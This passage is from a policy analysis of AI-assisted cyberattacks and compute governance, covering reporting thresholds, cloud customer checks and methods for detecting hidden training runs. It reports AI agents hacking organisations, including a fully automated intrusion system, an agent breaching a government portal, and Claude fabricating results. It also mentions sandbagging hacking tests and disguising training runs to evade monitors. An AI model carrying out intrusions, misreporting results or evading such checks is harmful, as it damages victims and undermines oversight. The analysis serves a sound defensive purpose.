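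Any such law has to deal with the risk that a company's incident report may become evidence in a lawsuit, because a candid account includes what its engineers knew and when. Cluster reports largely avoid this problem, since a company that reports having 30,000 chips isn't admitting any fault. The Force has reportedly urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That may make reports franker, but also let some careless companies avoid penalties.

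### What developers and victims can't see

Incident reports come after the harm, and recently long after. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. The visa applications are more worrying in one respect, because Anthropic took about four months to notice the one from May, and the case for relying on developers depends on them knowing what their own models are doing.

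A report that comes too late to help the victim of an attack can still give everyone else early warning. If a model hacks a company during testing and the developer reports it promptly, the government learns what the model can do before criminals have access to it.

The gap left by open-weight and stolen models is harder to close, because tiers, bans and monitoring do nothing once somebody else has the weights. A developer can still test an open-weight model, but can act on the results only before publishing it. Microsoft's plan would exempt such models from government testing.

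Preventing theft depends on how well the developer guards the weights. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat guarding them as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Supporters of tiered access have particular reason to agree, since one successful theft would give a foreign state something better than Mythos, which it could use without applying for access or being monitored.

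Testing can also miss models, because testers have to know a model exists before they can test it. Larkfield, the fictional developer in Ohio, did not sign the accord, and the June order does not require it to report its model. If it doesn't, the NSA may not learn about the model until customers do.

### Where the two approaches need each other

A cluster report would fix that last problem. Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have heard of Larkfield's model almost five months before it was finished, long enough to arrange a test, and they could have ignored the model if it turned out to be bad at hacking. A cluster report adds much less for the developers that signed the accord, because the government already knows about their models. Its value depends on how likely an unmonitored company is to train a dangerous model. That may not be very likely, but the reports would also have cost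 little.

Checks on cloud customers matter mainly for a hacker who runs a downloaded model on rented chips, because the model's developer can't monitor him. If he instead uses the model through an account with the developer, a check on the cloud customer identifies only the developer. If he owns the chips, there is no cloud customer to check, and his targets have to rely on having already fixed their software.

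GovAI, whose researchers helped write the standard case for watching compute, now also argues for better incident reporting. It evidently sees no need to choose between the two approaches, and on the substance that seems right. But they compete for money and political attention. A small web host can't spend the same money on both checking customers and securing its servers, and a government that has just persuaded six companies to regulate themselves may feel less need to ask who owns the chips.

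If a legislature could pass only one measure against AI-assisted hacking, compulsory testing with tiered access would probably do more than either cluster reports or cloud checks. It deals with the dangerous ability itself and gives defenders a chance to use that ability first. But the head start lasts only until someone steals the weights or publishes an equally capable model.

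## Do hackers need large amounts of computing power?

The owners of very large clusters would have filed the Commerce Department's cluster reports, so a hacker would have appeared in one only if they used such a cluster. Published accounts of the best-known AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026 contain no evidence that the hackers did. They used models that other people had trained, and often used other people's machines too.

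### Espionage through Anthropic's own service

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state-linked group that the company caught in September 2025 had tried to break into about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

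The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Anthropic's service ran the model. They had to supply some machines on which Claude could use security-testing tools, and a program that split each attack into small jobs. Most of the security-testing tools were open source, and the group wrote little malware of its own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved major steps such as moving from scouting to breaking in, and decided what to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to use it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

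At its peak, the campaign ran at several operations per second. No person can type that fast, which is partly how Anthropic knew the attack was automated. But this is very little traffic for a company with millions of users, and an inspector counting Anthropic's chips would not have noticed the campaign. The hackers eventually set off Anthropic's misuse detection because they kept going for so long.

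Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check what it reported. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### An attack that ran unattended

A year later some hackers had apparently got past that obstacle. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, describes a hacking system that the company's threat researchers call exploit_agent. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion.

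The system watches for security updates to widely used software, works out what each update repaired, and attacks computers that don't have it yet. "Fully automated" describes how the system ran after somebody had built it and switched it on. The stolen data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google did not name a group or state. It called the hackers Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian, which is fairly weak evidence, since anyone can add such comments.

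The hackers combined frontier models with local models, which ran on machines they controlled. One of their files had instructions on where to enter API keys, the passwords that give a program access to an online service. This suggests that the frontier models ran in the model developers' data centers, through accounts that the hackers had opened, bought or stolen.

According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), Google's researchers found the system because the hackers had left the server exposed to the internet with data stolen from victims still on it. Google did not disclose how many break-ins had succeeded. It said that such tools often leave traces that security teams can recognise, and that some of the attacks the tools write do not work.

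Two other cases from 2026 look similar. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (July 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked organisations in Asia using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, published by the security firm VULONE in October, describes a China-linked operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. The operator used a single server, though it may have done little more than pass instructions to models running elsewhere. VULONE is a vendor describing its own discovery, so the numbers deserve some caution.

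### The Binance theft

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). It is unclear whether the hackers needed any AI of their own.

The preparations took months. Binance says the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's internal AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). The AI helped them reach the devices of the engineers responsible for Binance's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

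It is hard to tell how much the AI mattered. According to Binance, it was one part of the attack, and without it the hackers might never have reached those engineers. The rest of the preparation relied on deceiving people and tampering with software, which hackers did long before AI. The thieves then moved the money in thousands of transactions that looked automated, but an ordinary script can do that.

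However much the AI tool helped the hackers, they did not have to supply the computing power for it, because they used the AI of the company they were stealing from.

| | Espionage campaign | exploit_agent | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | group linked by Anthropic to the Chinese state | Russian speakers, otherwise unidentified | North Korea's TraderTraitor, according to the FBI |
| Model | Claude | several, both frontier and local | behind an internal Binance tool |
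| Who ran it | Anthropic | probably the developers, plus the hackers | presumably Binance or a supplier |
| Automation | 80 to 90% of tactical work | every stage of the intrusion | one step of several involved AI |
| How it came to light | Anthropic detected the misuse | Google found an exposed server | the money was gone |

### A break-in for $168

A laboratory test reported in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a better idea of what an AI-run attack costs. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the British institute has built so far. In April, a model had completed one of the institute's earlier simulations for the first time, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

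The institute spent five months on the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute then had three of OpenAI's models attack the network without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
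|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median cost was about 60% lower than its predecessor's. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before.

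The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

The lack of a security team may be the most important of these conditions. If real AI attacks are as noisy as Google says, alert defenders would have plenty of time to notice one in 15 hours. The safeguards matter a lot to a hacker with an ordinary OpenAI account, but not to one who has stolen a model's weights or downloaded an equally capable model and removed its safeguards.

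Such a download may be only months away if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The AI Security Institute measured a longer lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025. It has warned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

### From dollars to operations

The thresholds count operations, so comparing them with the test means converting dollars into operations. Rental prices vary with the provider and the contract, but $2 an hour for an H100 is a reasonable round figure:

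$168 ÷ $2 per chip-hour = 84 chip-hours

84 chip-hours × 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour at full speed ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

The reporting threshold for training, 10^26 operations, is about 330,000 times larger.

This estimate is a rough upper limit because it assumes that the whole $168 paid for chips running at their theoretical maximum speed. OpenAI's prices also have to cover its other costs, and chips running a finished model usually fall far short of their top speed. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the true figure could also be higher. But even if it is ten times higher, the threshold is still 33,000 times larger. A real company with a good security team might also be ten times harder to break into than Zero Energy, in which case the attack would cost $1,680.

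Some hackers do use a lot more than this, at other people's expense. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's cloud account or steal its access to AI models, and the company gets the bill. Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million in total. At $2 an hour each, $100,000 a day would pay for about 2,100 H100s running around the clock.

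| What the money paid for | Operations, at most | How many times larger 10^26 is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, $50 | 9 × 10^19 | 1.1 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, $168 | 3 × 10^20 | 330,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra's median run, $429 | 8 × 10^20 | 130,000 |
| The worst LLMjacking bills, $1 million | 1.8 × 10^24 | 56 |

Even a stolen account that runs up a $1 million bill uses less than 2% of the operations in a reportable training run. Criminals also sell some of this access to others, so one bill can cover many users.

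The gap in speed is also large. An eight-chip H100 server manages about 8 × 10^15 operations per second. The cluster threshold is 10^20:

10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (8 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 12,500.

That server would take about 400 years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. A median Zero Energy run would fit on it, since 84 chip-hours over 15.4 hours is an average of five or six chips.

In practice, a hacker can only rent five or six chips' worth of GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI, which serves many customers from each copy of the model. A hacker who had stolen the weights would need enough chips to hold a whole copy, perhaps a few dozen. Renting 32 H100s for 15.4 hours would cost just under $1,000, and they would still be about 3,000 times slower than the cluster threshold. He could probably use them to attack several companies at once for the same money.

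### Where large clusters still matter

The $168 leaves out the cost of making GPT-6.2 Astra. An attack is this cheap only because OpenAI had already paid to train the model, presumably on a cluster far too large for a criminal gang to obtain. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time, while its successors never failed in a completed run. That improvement happened at OpenAI, which would have had to file reports under the 2024 proposal. This is good evidence for the supporters' view that the time to learn about a dangerous model is before its release. It is weaker evidence for using the number of training operations to decide who must report, because better training methods may have caused the improvement.

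Supporters can also point out that the known cases are a biased sample. Investigators learned of the espionage campaign because the hackers used a monitored service, and of exploit_agent because the hackers left a server open. A careful state that trained its own model and ran it on its own machines would have made neither mistake, and nobody outside would know. The lack of known cases therefore doesn't show that no state has done this.

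States have a good reason to try training their own models. The group that Anthropic caught lost its accounts, and it might well prefer a model that no American company can switch off. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 70 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The $6.3 billion from Binance would pay for 45 such runs. North Korea could not easily spend it that way, though, because it would have to launder the money and then find someone willing to rent it 100,000 chips for a month. A report on a foreign customer's training run would be useful in exactly this situation.

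The other reason to want a large cluster is to run many attacks at once. Zero Energy was one network, but a state might want to attack thousands of organisations at the start of a war. At five or six H100s per attack, a thousand simultaneous attacks would take about 5,500 chips, and around 18,000 would take the 100,000 chips in a cluster at the threshold. A state could also use that many chips to search the world's software for unknown flaws. Google counted 22 such flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, though Otto doesn't attribute the whole increase to AI.

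However, attacks are much easier to spread out than training. The chips in a training run have to exchange results every second, while an agent attacking a bank has no such need to communicate with one attacking a hospital. A state could rent 50 chips from each of 110 providers and run its thousand attacks from there, with each rental far below a reporting threshold. It could also hide the work inside a cluster already reported for other reasons.

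### What officials would have learned from a cluster report

A cluster report would have contained nothing useful about hackers who rent servers to launch attacks. The server that hosted exploit_agent and the one that VULONE found would both have been far below the threshold, so even a complete list of the world's large clusters would not have included them.

The answer is almost the same for hackers who run a finished model. The clusters behind Claude were probably large enough to report in 2025, but the report would have given their location and speed and nothing about the people using the model. Local models like the ones in exploit_agent run on too few chips to be reportable. The only exception would be a hacker who ran many thousands of agents in his own cluster, and officials would still have learned only that the cluster existed.

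Reports on training could have helped, although none of these attackers is known to have trained a large model. If the training of a model like Claude passed 10^26 operations, officials might have learned about its hacking abilities from its developer's test results before the Chinese group used them. But a report that Anthropic filed in the summer of 2025 might well have understated the danger. The company had expected these abilities to keep developing, but it wrote afterwards that the speed of their development stood out.

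## Does a compute threshold single out the models that can hack?

Officials hear nothing about a model that hacks well if it falls below the reporting threshold, and they spend their time reading about harmless models if dozens of those fall above it. At the end of 2026, a threshold of 10^26 operations probably still catches the models that hack best, but it is much worse at catching models that are only good enough to be useful to a criminal.

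### The case for a crude measure

Heim and Koessler (2024) defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* but conceded that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Extra compute most reliably reduces a model's "loss", its error when predicting data, but loss is only loosely connected to ability, and even more loosely to risk.

They prefer compute anyway because a regulator can get the figure before training starts and check it with the cloud provider, whereas nobody can test a model's hacking ability until the model exists. A compute threshold is also hard to cheat. A developer can train a model to do badly on a hacking test while keeping the ability, but a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold without changing its methods gets a weaker model.

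Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold as a first filter to determine which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards they need. They compare this to a European law that makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users assess their risks, although reaching that number does not itself make a platform dangerous.

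Sara Hooker criticized thresholds the same year in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published by the AI company Cohere. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and expected fixed thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed existing rules that used them.

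The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, raised a similar objection to the Commerce Department's proposed rule. It wanted the reporting duty to depend on a model's performance, because a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than one trained with more. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, part of the same department, had already drafted guidelines that judged models by their capabilities.

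All three were writing before any known model had reached the American threshold. By December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Later research partly supports both sides. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that progress among the most capable models came mainly from more compute, as Heim and Koessler's filter requires. But it also found that the compute needed to reach more modest levels of ability had fallen by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied, so Hooker's objection is much stronger for less capable models.

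### The same ability from a smaller training run

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations can be matched with 10^25 after

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The chip time would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster at the old American threshold would have ten times as many chips. After another 2.1 years, 1,000 H100s would be enough.

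The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate at two to six times a year.

Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but called its method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. It found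 a fall of 16 to 60 times a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about 2.7 times | 28 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 to 40 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 10 times (median) | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

MIRI's and Epoch AI's figures could both be right, because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, while MIRI's includes later improvements. MIRI's also reflects how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another developer has already reached and that it can copy. This follower's rate is arguably more relevant to a rule about hacking, because a second developer's model can do as much damage as the first developer's.

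*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card with a peak speed of roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, running for a year at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^21 operations. If the compute needed to train such a model started at 10^26 operations, it would fall to that level in a little over ten years if it shrank threefold a year, and in less than three years if it shrank sixtyfold a year. This estimate ignores the card's limited memory, and nobody knows whether either rate can continue for that long.

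### Why the price of an answer is a different number

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year over five years. This figure would shorten the 2.1 years calculated above to under 11 months, but it does not apply there because that calculation is about the compute used to train a model.

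The price also depends on factors unrelated to training, such as cheaper chips and developers' profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra until competitors catch up.

Some of the fall in price comes from using *more* training compute. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it costs less to run, which lowers the price but moves the training run closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute gives a tenfold saving in inference. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware from the price data and found remaining efficiency gains of around threefold a year,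 according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of answering exam questions matters more to a hacker's budget. If the cost of hacking fell as fast, the $168 break-in from the British test would cost about $13 a year later.

### More computing during the attack

A finished model often does better with more time to reason through a problem in steps, or to make many attempts and keep the best one. This extra work doesn't count toward the model's training compute, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it among the things current thresholds miss.

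Heim and Koessler foresaw part of this problem. They cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it could match models above the American threshold while legally remaining below it. They suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They also argued that these techniques help large models too, so the largest would stay ahead.

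That second argument works if the aim is to find the world's best hacking model, but it works less well if the aim is to protect a bank with an unpatched server, because a second-rate model may be able to break in.

Hackers can also afford extra inference more easily than most users. If the trade-off between training and inference works in both directions, spending ten times as much on running a model could make up for 10 to 100 times less training. A company with millions of chatbot users could hardly pay ten times as much for every answer, but a hacker would pay $1,680 instead of $168. This must have limits, since a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail however long it runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the British test network, and it is unclear whether a bigger budget would have helped.

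Developers and regulators also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and recounting after every adjustment would be impractical, though they knew of a case where fine-tuning had added about 14%. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 14% more from fine-tuning has a total of 1.03 × 10^26. This is above California's threshold, which includes fine-tuning, but the model would fall below it if only pretraining counted.

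The cluster threshold has a similar weakness. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each operation per second therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s could run correspondingly more hacking agents, though its owner would report the same speed.

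### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student picks up some of the teacher's ability with much less compute than the teacher needed, so it can stay below a threshold that the teacher crossed.

The EU AI Act partly addresses this. Its preamble says that the total should include synthetic data generation, so the computation used to produce the teacher's answers counts towards the student's total. But its list of examples does not mention the teacher's own training run. If a student takes 10^24 operations to train and its teacher took 9 × 10^26, the developer could presumably leave out the larger number. Including it would make little sense, because every small company that trained a model on a leading model's answers would then be over the threshold.

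*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differ by up to 61 times in how much compute they need for the same ability. If the least efficient developer needs 10^26 operations, the most efficient needs about 1.6 × 10^24. A threshold between those figures would cover the least efficient developer's model but not the most efficient developer's, even though the two models would be equally good at hacking.

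Small developers may gain less from others' progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many of the best-known improvements in training methods help mainly in large runs. For tiny runs of 10^16 operations, ten years of new methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain researchers had estimated for the field. This suggests small training runs won't become dangerous as soon as the headline rates imply.

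But better data can help where better methods do not. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training methods with each year's public data from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 operations. At that size, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better methods made it only 3.7 times more efficient. The data came from public collections of text rather than a stronger model's answers, so the study did not test distillation. Still, it suggests that such answers should help a small run a great deal.

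Hacking skills are harder to distill from a model with strong cyber safeguards, because it will refuse many of the requests whose answers would make the best training data. A developer would do better with a teacher model whose weights it holds, since it can remove the safeguards.

### Models that anyone can download

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, attacked the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and wrote programs to exploit them. It succeeded against six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. The American training reports would not have covered a model that a Chinese company trained in China.

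Some open-weight models can run on a consumer graphics card. At the end of 2025, the best of these were a year or less behind the leading models on general benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

Whether the threshold would catch these followers during training depends on how fast training efficiency improves. Suppose an open-weight developer matches GPT-6 Astra after seven months, the longer end of the British institute's latest estimate. If efficiency triples each year, the follower would need about 5 × 10^26 operations, still far above the American threshold. If it improves sixtyfold a year, MIRI's upper figure, the follower would need about 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The available estimates can't settle which rate is right, so the threshold may already be failing to catch developers trying to match the leaders.

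### Large models that are no danger

A threshold can also catch too much, since a video generator may need an enormous training run and still be useless to a hacker.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross each threshold. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models that developers release, and that large and small models would split that share in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

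| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast relies on a database of notable models, so it probably misses some smaller ones. But it also counts some models that would not fall under American or European law.

Eighty-one models in total is not many for a national agency to read about. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, and even several times that number would be manageable if they only had to answer questions. The error becomes expensive when a law also requires every developer above the threshold to test its models thoroughly and protect their weights against spies. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb that duties should be lighter when the measure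 is cruder seems sensible here.

### Hacking scores and training totals

The direct way to check whether a compute threshold singles out the models that can hack would be to rank models by training compute and by hacking ability, then compare the rankings. The public data for this is poor. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

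GPT-6 Astra most clearly fits what supporters of thresholds would predict. It has the highest compute estimate, and it broke into the British test network in every completed run.

The rest of the evidence is less clear. The seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None is from Anthropic, which restricted its Claude Mythos Preview in April because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic may have got more hacking ability out of less compute, or its models may be missing from the database. The Firefox result did not include a compute figure for GLM 5.3.

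At most, this evidence shows that a very large model is likely to hack well. It doesn't show that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is safe, and it gives no reason to choose 10^26 over 3 × 10^25. Compulsory reports would have helped fill these gaps, because officials would have received test results and could have asked the same companies for the total compute used in training.

### Moving the number

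The simplest fix is to update the threshold, as both Biden's order and the EU AI Act told officials to do, but deciding whether to raise or lower it is hard.

To keep catching models of the same ability, the threshold has to fall. At threefold progress a year, the October 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations would now be about 3.3 × 10^24, below the European threshold. A training run of that size would cost around $5 million in chip time, so the reporting duty would reach startups and perhaps some universities. The reason for preserving that particular level of ability is also unclear. No known model had reached 10^26 operations when officials chose the threshold, so they could not have known what such a model could do.

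A threshold meant to catch only the leading models should rise with them. Kumar and Manning considered setting it at one tenth of the largest training run to date. They expected this to catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so officials' workload would hardly grow. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest run, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 operations, close to the old American threshold and nearly 30 times higher than the one adjusted for efficiency. But because it would keep rising, a model that could break into a hospital's network this year would fall below it in a year or two while remaining just as capable.

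For hacking, there is some reason to let that happen. Defenders also fix flaws and get better tools, and Heim and Koessler list such adaptation as one reason a threshold might not need to fall as fast as efficiency improves. But the fixes protect the hospital only if it has installed them.

A third option is "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its developer's methods. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it yet, because there is no agreed way to measure it and an outsider would need the developer's secrets to check the result.

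### Adding a test, or looking at the company

The Center for Data Innovation wanted performance thresholds, but these could not replace compute thresholds entirely because a developer can't supply a score before it has a model, so some researchers want both. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, treats compute as a first measure to find models that need closer evaluation.

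A law could also require any developer whose model scored above a set level on a cheap, standard hacking test to notify the government, whatever the size of the training run. This would cover efficient developers and distilled models. But it would rely on developers to test their own models honestly, and a company that preferred not to know the result could skip the test unless the law required it. Requiring every developer to take the test would burden thousands of small projects, most of which could not produce a dangerous model.

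The Center for Data Innovation also worries about such a burden. Volunteers in several countries may build an open-source model together, and it is often unclear who owns or possesses it, so nobody would be clearly responsible for the report. This objection would be fair at a threshold of 3 × 10^24 operations, but it is weak at 10^26, because somebody has to pay about $140 million for the chips and can fill in the form.

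The last fix is to base the reporting duty on the size of the company. A large developer would have to report all its powerful models, including small ones distilled from its own large ones, and nobody would argue about whether fine-tuning counts. California and New York already do this in part, by placing their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Revenue doesn't reliably show who can train a dangerous model, though. Larkfield, the fictional developer, could buy its chips with investors' money and finish its model before selling anything. A test based on chip and research spending would cover Larkfield, but it would miss a small team that distilled a good hacking model from an open-weight one for a few hundred thousand dollars. Heim and Koessler's compute threshold would miss that team too. Any rule that covered it would also have to cover almost everyone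 who trains models.

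## Can cloud providers recognise a dangerous customer, and are reports used?

If a small team rents chips to distil a hacking model, the cloud company knows the name the team gave, how it paid and how many chips it used each hour. Supporters of customer checks hope the company could recognise such a team and tell the government. A cloud company can usually tell what kind of computing a customer is doing, but rarely why. Banks have reported suspicious customers for decades, and they send the authorities far more reports than anyone follows up.

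### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues asked which facts a provider can learn without opening a customer's files. They read privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | yes | much of it |
| Billing | type and number of chips, hours of use | yes | hardly at all |
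| Whole cluster | power draw, traffic between machines | yes | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | how busy the chips and their memory are | some do | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content | code and data | no | |

Billing records are the most reliable information a provider has about a customer. He can lie about his name, but the provider's own systems assign the chips and count the hours. A customer who rents 500 H100s for a week gets 84,000 chip-hours, enough for at most 3 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/330 of the reporting threshold for a training run, so the provider can rule out a reportable run from billing records alone.

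The other rows in the table help when a customer has rented enough computing power to be a concern. In a very large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay steadily busy for weeks and exchange data in a regular pattern, with little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users. Egan and Heim suggest starting with how the chips are networked and the hours booked, because customers normally specify both when they order.

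### Training or inference?

Training a model leaves physical traces, because learning from a text uses roughly three times as much energy as just reading it. The model first processes the text, then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. This backward step takes about twice as much computing as the forward one.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used this difference to teach a program to recognise training. They gave it nine routine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine models of NVIDIA chip. It was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of the training and wrongly flagging 3% of the other work. Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 ways. The program caught nearly all the disguised jobs that ran on several chips at once, but it caught 43% of those with the hardest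 disguise, which they designed with knowledge of how the program worked.

Anyone who controls a machine's basic software can forge these readings. A cloud provider can take them itself, but a government checking on it must either trust its readings or measure from outside the machine. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

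*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training runs in the power use of a whole facility. During training, the chips pause about once a second to exchange results, which makes the facility's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Disguising a run well enough to hide it from most five-minute checks raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267% in small trials, and a full day of monitoring would still catch most such runs. Because the method detects only the rhythm, other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it.

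These results are encouraging for finding large training runs, but none comes from a working cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated their data center. Heim and colleagues had warned in 2024 that laboratory workloads are tidier than real ones, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

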